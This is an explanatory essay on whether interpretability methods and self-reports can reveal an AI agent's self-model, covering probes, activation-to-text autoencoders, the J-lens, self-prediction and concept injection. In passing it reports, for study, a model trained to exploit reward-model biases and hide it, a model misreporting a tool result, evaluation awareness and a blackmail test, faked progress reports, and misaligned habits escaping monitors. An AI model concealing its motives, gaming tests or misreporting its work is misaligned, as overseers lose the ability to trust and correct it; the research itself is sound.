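With Llama 4 Scout, almost every agent ended up firmly in favour of roads. Each comment came across as slightly more favourable to roads than the speaker's belief, and the small errors added up over many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated only beliefs that favoured roads, so a mild 0.35 came across as a stronger 0.24. The two GPT models exaggerated in both directions, and the errors largely cancelled out. Stubborn agents resisted the drift because the rule kept pulling them back towards their starting beliefs.

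The same model wrote and rated the comments, so the experiment can't show which step introduced the bias. The researchers could still detect the bias because the log recorded the belief and the rating separately. If the opinions had existed only inside the language model, the researchers might have missed the bias and reported that the townspeople had come to love their roads.

There are also only nine phrases for describing a belief, so an agent at 0.46 and one at 0.54 receive the same description, and their speech can't reflect the difference. The agents only talked, and only about one invented topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on their beliefs.

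Developers who need an entry to govern an action can have a script choose the action instead of the model, as the scripted reader did for the robot. For example, a program could store how often the agent gets dates wrong and run a date check whenever the rate passes 2%. Anyone could then read the line of code that links the record to the behaviour. But this works only for decisions that the developers foresaw, and they presumably use a language model because they can't foresee them all.

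## What can be read of a self-model inside the network

An agent's stored self-knowledge is never its whole self-model, because decisions that no script covers depend on the network. Training shaped that network before the agent wrote its first entry in the store.

Developers have to look for the rest in the activations. They can learn what information the network contains at a given moment, but they need further experiments to learn whether the network uses that information.

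### Probes and unused information

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent's network registers that a date is doubtful. The developer records activations from a thousand cases in which the agent gave a date, labels each case right or wrong, and trains a probe to predict the label. The usual kind computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

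where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that training adjusts, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the date is wrong. If the probe does well on new cases, the activations contain information that helps to predict errors. That may be a sign of doubt, or only a sign that the question was hard.

The network may also not use the information a probe can read. For example, suppose a layer's activation has two numbers. $h_1$ is 1 if the user has asked for a date check, and $h_2$ is 1 if the prompt mentions a missed deadline. Each is otherwise 0. If the network checks the date when $2h_1 + 0h_2$ is greater than 1, a probe can read the missed deadline from $h_2$ with perfect accuracy, yet $h_2$ has no effect on the decision. If the network instead checked the date when $2h_1 + 2h_2$ was greater than 1, the missed deadline would trigger a check, but the probe would give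 the same result.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the workings of neural networks, dates the heyday of probing to 2016–2019. Researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as sentence length or grammatical category from a layer's activations, and they catalogued a large amount of information that was present. Amnesic probing, a later technique, also tests whether the network uses this information. Researchers remove the information that a probe relies on and see whether the network's output changes. In the example, they would set $h_2$ to 0, which changes the decision only if the rule gives $h_2$ some weight.

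Probes also find only the parts of a self-model that the developer thought to look for. Training them takes labelled examples, and nobody has reliable labels for a property such as "the network represents the agent as careful".

### Turning activations into English and back

Anthropic's system for translating activations into English needs no such labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

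1. The model under study processes some text, and the researchers record one activation $h$, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A verbalizer, which is a second copy of the model, receives $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a short explanation $z$.
3. A reconstructor, which is a copy that stops at the layer $h$ came from, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original activation.
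4. Training adjusts both copies to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible.

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The systems for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

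### Why a good reconstruction can come with false text

This training doesn't require the text to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "soup" whenever the model was about to check a date and "ladder" whenever it wasn't. The reconstructor could learn this code and use it to recover the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took two precautions against such codes. Before the main training, they taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. During training, they penalised it for drifting from that style. They then tested the verbalizer's explanations by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the explanations apparently depend on their ordinary meaning.

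The text's meaning can still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Directions to "the house with the red door" can get a visitor to the right house even if the door is brown, as long as no other house fits better.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released system, using its reconstructor as the judge. The judge correctly matched an activation with its own explanation, rather than one from a different conversation, in all 320 comparisons. In a second test, the alternatives were versions of the same explanation with one claim changed to something false about the conversation. The judge picked the original in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, where guessing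 would give 50%. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this result is hard to distinguish from chance. A human reader would probably do no better, because humans can't compare each version with the real activation as the judge did.

False claims about a conversation are easier to catch, because anyone can check the transcript. There is no comparable record for checking an explanation's claim that "the model regards itself as careful with dates".

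### How often the explanations are wrong

The text becomes more informative as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation the model could infer from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the score for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

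But a substantial share of the explanations' statements about the text the model had read were false, and training did not reduce that share. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about themes were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for themes and recurring claims, and not relying on any single statement.

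Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that in three families of open models, explanations of activations became more useful for predicting what a model would do as training went on, but also contained more unsupported details. A different training signal, which rewards text for distinguishing between distributions of possible activations, kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in errors.

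More training isn't always better either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations could reveal, for instance, that a model had made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, but *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that it is the figure these systems report and the main one their users rely on.

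### Checking the findings from the Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Because the explanations could be wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them by other means, partly during the audit and partly in later experiments.

| Behaviour | What the explanations suggested | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | The model represented the user as a native Russian speaker | Searching the training data | Prompts translated into English were paired with answers left in the original language |
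| The model reported 491 after a rigged tool returned 492 | It had worked out 491 beforehand and used that | Tracing which internal features contributed to the answer | The earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result |
| Asked for an odd number, the model gave an even one after a hint that even numbers earned a reward | It represented even numbers as rewarded | Editing "reward" to "penalty" and adding the resulting change to the activations | It gave odd numbers more often |
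| The model behaved well in safety tests | It represented the situation as a test | Comparing tests with real use, making prompts more realistic, and steering activations | Mentions of testing generally rose and fell as expected |

The Russian case is the most convincing because the explanations led the researchers to predict something outside the network, which they then found. The tool case matters for self-knowledge graphs because an agent that wrote entries from its own reports might store "I ran the code and it returned 491", which is false. The model's answer conflicted with the tool's, but its response left this out. The explanation pointed to where the number really came from.

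The evidence from the reward case is weaker. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added change carries the content of the edit, so the model may simply have reacted as if its prompt had penalised even numbers. That would show that the internal state affected the choice, but not that the state was a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

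In the safety tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the explanations described the situation as a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions and above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but it could represent an artificial-sounding prompt or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. In one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed less awareness of being tested than the model's output did. A trait that never appears in the explanations may therefore still be in the network.

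### Whether the text adds anything to the input

An explanation could also be accurate but give developers no new information. If the prompt contains the deadline entry and the explanation mentions care with dates, the verbalizer may only have recovered that entry from the activation.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods for turning activations into text, using questions such as which currency a country uses. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, one method answered correctly 64% of the time on average and the other 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text, without the activations. Ministral 8B scored higher from the text alone than with either method. Correct answers to these questions therefore can't show that a method reads anything beyond the input.

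Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with facts that only one of the models knew. They trained the model under study on biographies of invented people, with attributes such as a favourite food, and asked an untrained verbalizer about them. Its accuracy was zero. They then reversed the roles, so that only the verbalizer knew the people. A faithful translation would contain none of these facts, but one method named the person's favourite food in 45% of cases. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain only part of that, and the verbalizer was reporting its own knowledge.

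Li and colleagues tested only small models and did not test natural language autoencoders. The concern still applies, because the verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder is also a copy of a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with access to the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests.

They also ran an audit in which the answer was not in the input. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal what it was doing. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because an invented research paper in its training data listed this as something reward models prefer. An automated auditor using the explanations could identify this motive without access to the training data, and the explanations sometimes described the behaviour as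 a known reward-model bias.

This is close to what a developer would want from reading a self-model, since it concerns what a model represents about its own conduct but doesn't disclose. However, the researchers built the verbalizer from the modified model, so it had the same background knowledge. It might have detected only chocolate in the activation and supplied the rest from that knowledge. In that case, the finding would still reflect what the modified model had learned, but the knowledge might not have been active when the model wrote the recipe.

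### Reading what a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a method that doesn't need a second model to write the text. It is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activation at one position would affect the network's final layer, there and at later positions, and average the results over 1,000 texts:

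$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this table of averages and then apply the step that the model normally uses to turn its final layer into word scores:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

The result is a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, these are words that such an activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not it says them in this one. Anthropic describes them as what the model could talk about if asked.

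For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the middle layers. To find out whether the model uses this representation, the researchers exchanged it for another. Each word has a direction $v$ in the space of activations. With $V = [v_{\text{spider}}\ v_{\text{ant}}]$, they measured how much of each direction the activation contained, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest alone:

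$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the entries of $c$. If $c$ was $(5, 1)$, it became $(1, 5)$. The model then answered "6". Over 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of cases with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also used the method to test how much of what a probe finds the model uses in its reasoning. They built probes for the unspoken concepts in 90 questions and split each probe into two parts. One part, typically 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, could be written as a combination of a few J-lens directions. Swapping only this part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part at its original value. So most of what a probe detects may have little to do with how the model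 reasons, even when the probe is accurate.

### Visible but unused, and used but invisible

Another experiment shows the difference between information that is present in a real network and information the network uses. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and then did one of several tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout in every task. The researchers replaced it with "French" while the model was reading the question.

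| Task | Answer normally | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the passage's language was about equally visible in the readout for all the tasks, but the model's answers depended on that representation only when it had to name the language or reason from it. Similarly, a developer who saw "careful" in the readout before an agent checked a date couldn't tell from the readout alone whether that representation led the agent to check.

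Conversely, a model can use information that the readout doesn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping any numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, the numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

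The researchers describe tasks like continuing a text as automatic. They warn that a misaligned behaviour could become just as automatic with enough training and then escape detection. A well-practised habit of checking dates might also escape detection, because the agent would check every date without "check" or "careful" ever appearing in the readout.

### What the readout shows about the assistant

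A language model represents many characters, so a developer who finds a trait in the activations also has to find out which character it belongs to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* summarises work by Lu and colleagues, who found that models represent the assistant with much the same machinery as other characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. This overlap makes it harder to interpret directions such as the one in *The Assistant Axis* that separates the assistant from other roles.

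Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant, seems to give the assistant's point of view more weight. The researchers compared a post-trained model with its base version. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the post-trained model's readout included "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still reading the message. At the same point, the base model's readout included words such as "pain" and "now".

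The finished model's readout also contained signs that it was monitoring its own behaviour. When it played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of its turn. The researchers asked about its preferences, for example between animal welfare and cheap food, and then made its answer begin with the option it had ranked lower. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout right after the choice, yet in 88% of these cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. A self-knowledge graph built from a log of these answers would record a preference that the model doesn't normally express, and the log would contain no sign of the conflict.

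The J-lens also detected the hidden objective of a model trained, like the Haiku 3.5 variant, to exploit reward-model biases. Near the start of the model's answers, the lens consistently showed "reward" or "bias", alongside "assistant" and "bot", even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" It showed neither "reward" nor "bias" in a version trained without the objective. The J-lens doesn't use a separate verbalizer that could have supplied these words. But the researchers knew which words to count, which an auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know.

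To test whether such representations affect conduct, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real, the training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more prominent in the readout. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score back to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the new representations caused most of the improvement. In a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, removal reversed only part of the gain.

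The J-lens misses much of what happens in the network. The directions it uses account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It can only identify concepts that are single items in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

The lens also produces a list of words without showing how they relate. "Careful", "dates" and "mistake" could mean that the agent is careful because of a past mistake, or that the user has made a mistake and wants careful help with dates. It's easy to choose the interpretation that fits the story. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* similarly says that J-lens has clearly found something significant, but that people can read too much into explanations made after seeing the results.

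### The deadline entry under each method

None of these experiments examined an agent with a self-knowledge graph, but their methods could apply to one. The table shows what each method could reveal about the claim "I double-check dates because I once got a deadline wrong".

| Method | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether the activations contain information about doubtful dates or past mistakes | Whether the network uses that information |
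| Natural language autoencoder | Whether mistakes or checking come up as themes that nobody was looking for | Whether a particular statement is true, and whether it comes from the activation or the verbalizer's own knowledge |
| J-lens | Whether words such as "wrong" or "verify" are prominent just before the agent handles a date | Whose mistake or habit the words describe, and any habit that has become automatic |
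| Swapping or removing a representation | Whether the decision to check depends on it | Whether the agent learned the habit from a real mistake |

Developers would learn most by combining the last method with a change to the prompt. They could give the agent the same task with and without the entry, and read the activations just before it decides whether to check a date. If "wrong" and "verify" appear in both cases, the network probably represents the risk of error even without the entry. If they appear only with the entry, the developers can remove the directions for those words from the activations and see whether the agent stops checking. This would show how the entry affects the decision, while changing only the text would show only whether it does.

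Developers can't confirm from the activations that the agent got a deadline wrong in an earlier session. Its weights normally don't change between sessions, so the network gets information about the mistake only from text in the prompt. The same prompt would produce the same activations whether that text was true or false.

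## What the system's own reports can confirm

An agent's account of its past, like its activations, can't establish whether a stored entry is true. If the store contains a false entry about a missed deadline, the agent will probably confirm it.

Reports about the present or the near future might be more useful. A developer could ask the agent whether it will check the date in the next email, or whether it is unsure about a date it has just given. The first question is about future behaviour, and a colleague who had watched the agent for a month could probably answer it too. The second is about an internal state. An agent has privileged access to an internal state if it has information about that state that an observer could not get from the agent's inputs and outputs.

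### Predicting one's own behaviour

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested how well language models predict what they themselves will do. The researchers ran each model several times on a prompt and recorded its behaviour. In a separate query, they asked the model about that behaviour and compared the answer with the record. The prompts came from existing collections of school mathematics, programming, safety and social bias questions. The nine tasks included:

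- saying whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's answer
- estimating how likely the model is to answer a question correctly
- estimating how often its output would have a certain feature, such as a keyword
- choosing which part of a prompt affects its answer most
- writing an edit that would change its own answer

High accuracy on such questions can mean very little. Suppose an agent double-checks 95% of the dates it handles. If it always predicts "I will check", it will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about which dates it skips. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which knows only how the model behaves overall:

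$$\text{skill} = s_{\text{model}} - s_{\text{dummy}}.$$

The dummy always gives the most common answer when a question has a fixed set of answers, and the average when the question is numerical. An agent that predicted its own date checks with 96% accuracy would have a skill of only 0.01.

Most of the 18 models had some skill at predicting themselves, but they were far from perfect, and the most capable models were not always the best at it. Some small and mid-sized models were better than several leading ones at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change their answer.

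GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly, answering 623. When researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs, and Gemini did so in all 10. But when the researchers showed the models both versions and asked whether their final answers would differ, each answered no.

Claude Opus 4.7 made similar mistakes when predicting how it would write code. Asked for a function that finds the largest item in a list, it wrote an explicit loop in two of five runs. When the prompt also asked for helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`, it wrote a loop in all five. It had predicted that it would still use Python's built-in `max` function and just add dummy variables. On another problem, it put the probability of using a built-in function at 92%, because `max` was "the idiomatic and most common choice", but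 it used one in only one of five runs.

Zeng and colleagues chose these cases because they were failures, and five runs give only a rough idea of a model's habits. But Opus's reasons describe what a sensible programmer would do, so the model may have been predicting that programmer instead of itself. An agent could likewise say that it double-checks dates based on what careful assistants do, not on its own behavior.

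### Why better predictions don't show privileged access

Training can improve these predictions. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward three fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, for correct answers about their own recorded behaviour. Training on a mixture of the tasks raised all three models' average skill on questions from collections that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Training on one task often improved performance on others. Training models to predict how a change would affect a long simulated conversation improved the general scores of Llama and GPT-OSS but lowered Qwen's.

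If a model predicts its behaviour by examining its own decision process, it should do so better than other models can. Zeng and colleagues tested this by having Llama and Qwen predict each other's behaviour. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. When the researchers paired Qwen with GPT-OSS, self-prediction had an advantage on one task, estimating how likely a change was to alter the answer. Self-prediction had no consistent advantage across the experiments.

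The trained models may therefore have learned how language models in general respond to changes in a prompt. The comparison doesn't rule out privileged access, because a weak model with a little of it could still predict less accurately than a stronger model with none. But a developer who wants to predict an agent's behaviour might do better to ask a different model.

### Whether self-reports help an auditor

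A prediction can be useful wherever it comes from. In preliminary experiments, Zeng and colleagues gave models' self-reports to an auditor investigating why a model behaved as it did, and to a second model improving the first one's instructions. The effects were small and depended on the setting. The researchers conclude that such reports can suggest hypotheses, which people should then check against the model's behaviour.

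In one of the printed transcripts, a report was useful although it was wrong. A GPT-OSS model rated how wordy answers were on a scale from 0 to 4, and Claude Opus rewrote its instructions after each round. The GPT-OSS model got 1 of 10 ratings right, then reported that 4 meant "very concise" and that it had been using the scale backwards. Opus found that this contradicted the correct ratings and wrote new instructions that stated the direction of the scale. Two rounds later, the model got 4 of 10 right. In a comparison run without self-reports, Opus took 4 to mean the ideal length, and the score fell from 1 to 0.

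This is weak evidence that self-reports work, because all four correct ratings were 2s. Most of the correct ratings in the sample were also 2s, and by then the instructions told the model to choose 2 when in doubt, so Opus was doing more or less what the dummy predictor does.

### What models believe about themselves

Newer models still get basic facts about themselves wrong. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without giving them a system prompt (the hidden instructions that a chat service normally supplies). The models named the right family but not the right version or size. In an ordinary chat they can give the right answer because the system prompt contains it, so a correct answer there doesn't show that the model has stored self-knowledge.

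The models also misjudged their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general capability. When Variengien gave models web access and let them run code to test themselves, their estimates barely changed. Most of that small change came from the models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date. Variengien suggests that models may base their self-models more on what they have read about earlier models than on their own behaviour.

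This was a quick experiment, but if the suggestion is right, it is a good argument for keeping a store. A record of five hundred dates the agent has handled would give it information about its reliability that it apparently didn't learn in training. Its report would then summarize that record, which developers could read for themselves.

### Concept injection

To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers have to change the state while keeping the text the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by a method called concept injection, which Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens to neurosurgery. It has four steps:

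1. The researcher records a model's activations after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. The difference is a vector $v$ that represents bread.
2. A prompt explains to the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, the researcher adds the vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. On control trials, the researcher adds nothing.
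4. A second model grades the answers. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports an injection before mentioning that concept.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria. The table applies them to an agent that says "I am unsure about this date".

| Criterion | What it requires | How the agent's report could fail |
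|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the state is true | Nothing in the network corresponds to doubt |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state did | The agent says this because its store contains "I am bad with dates" |
| Internality | The state affects the description without going through the model's own output | The agent infers doubt from having just written "probably Tuesday" |
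| Metacognitive representation | The network represents the fact that it is in this state | Doubt makes the word "unsure" more likely, but nothing in the network registers the doubt as its own state |

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested. At the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 control trials. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests, gave many false alarms.

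These successes meet the first three criteria because the concept was present, the reports depended on it, and the model could not have inferred it from its own words, since it reported the injection before naming the concept. The evidence for the fourth is indirect. An injected concept might push a model to say "bread", but the model seems to need a further step to answer yes when asked whether anything has been injected. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors merely made "yes" more likely, and found that injecting them did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions that the model would normally answer with no.

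Most trials failed. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Success also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. Even the successful trials confirm only that the model detected something and named it correctly. Its descriptions of how the injection felt may be invented.

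Another of Lindsey's experiments tested a kind of claim closer to what an agent might write about itself. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply at a point where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. The account was still false, because the model had never chosen the word. If an agent stored "I meant to say that" after such an exchange, the entry would be false even though it was based partly on the agent's activations.

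### A model that denied what it had detected

A model can also have information about an injection and say that it detected nothing. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. By default, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" answer only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

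The probability of a yes after an injection rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. With the same document but no injection, the probability rose only to 0.8%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also looked at the layers before the output, using the logit lens, which works like the J-lens but without its table of averages. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but the last two or three layers suppressed this signal and the probability fell sharply.

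The signal included information about which concept the researchers had injected. With the most favourable prompt, the readout picked the injected concept from a list of nine almost every time when it was "programming" and 89% of the time when it was "death", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". Over all nine concepts, the readout carried 1.66 bits about which one was injected, compared with $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits for perfect identification. The readout could not have identified concepts this well from a general sense that something was wrong.

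However, the prompt's effect is hard to explain as helping the model introspect. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as giving it the true explanation. A poetic text raised the probability of a "yes" to 47% when nothing had been injected. With Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

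Injection also shifted answers to confusing questions unrelated to introspection, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, but it made little difference to easy factual questions. With several of the prompts, it shifted the answers to the confusing questions more than the answers about injection. Part of its effect may be on how the model resolves uncertainty.

A denial is therefore weak evidence for a developer. If an agent says it had no doubts about a date, it may have had none, or its final layers may have suppressed the doubt. A different document in the prompt might also have produced the opposite answer.

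### Which parts of the network produce the report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how an injection leads to a report. They gave models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or nowhere. The model had to name the affected word's label or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first piece of the answer, so the model had no earlier output of its own to draw on and nobody had to interpret a free-form reply. Guessing among the ten positions would be correct 10% of the time.

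| Model | Named the right position | Named a position when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 12.2% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the words. The choice of labels mattered a great deal. With digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials without an injection. The success rates are also inflated, because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials.

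The researchers examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In each model, they found 32 heads in the middle layers that affected whether the model reported a position at all, and called them gate heads. In a later layer, one or two router heads influenced which position it reported. Giving the gate heads their normal, uninjected values suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the location. This may explain why some models carry information about an injection but deny that one occurred, although Zou and colleagues studied different models from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

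Zou and colleagues also produced false reports by injecting a concept at one word and redirecting the router heads' attention to another. On average, each model's most frequent answer was then the position the heads had been redirected to, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. So the reports have an identifiable cause inside the network.

### Is it introspection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that existing experiments don't establish introspection in a strong sense. By its standard, a report must require privileged access, so that nobody could produce it from the input alone. The report must also come from a second-order representation, one that represents something about another of the network's representations.

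Some experiments fail the first condition. In one line of research, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same labels, but gave them only the numbers that represent the input words before any layer has processed them. The classifiers did about as well as the models, or better. In one test, prompts contradicted something a model knew, for instance by claiming that Rome is the capital of France, and the model had to predict how strongly it held its original belief. Gemma 3 27B chose the correct level out of three 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time.

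Similarly, an agent that reports more doubt about "03/04" than about "3 April" may be right, but anyone who knows that Americans and Britons write the day and month in different orders could have said the same.

Concept injection meets the first condition because the text stays the same, but Singh and colleagues object that it doesn't meet the second. In Lindsey's trials, the activations were unusual exactly when a researcher had altered them, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would give the same answers as one that represented the alteration. They compare such a model to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program could be highly accurate without monitoring its own states in any interesting sense.

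To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they often classified the new trials as injections. When given a third answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama still favoured injection and Qwen favoured no intervention. Neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

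Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, a model that detects a change inside itself is introspecting if its report is grounded and internal and isn't just a translation of the change into words. Zou and colleagues' controls also count against the simplest version of the objection. The models located injected random vectors of the same size less often than chance, so detecting unusually large activations can't explain the results. The models also failed to report the concept's position accurately when its name was written into the text and nothing was injected.

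This reply has merit, but the two groups mean partly different things by "introspection". A network could locate an unusual activation without representing it as a state of its own. Zou and colleagues did not test prompts like the ones about obsession that misled the larger models. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't inject anything into them.

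Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Models tend to deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves as AIs, which complicates the tests because it can affect their answers whatever they detect. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that factors other than introspection can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The companies' own models are still the most plausible candidates for introspection, so Shiller thinks it is up to researchers with access to them to show that they are different.

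Singh and colleagues also discuss evidence for privileged access from two earlier studies that did not use injections and had better controls. Both trained models for the purpose. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same information could, but Zeng and colleagues did not consistently find this advantage. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision, and the models could then report those weights accurately. The input did not contain the weights, so the models must have learned them. But the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing the decision as they made it.

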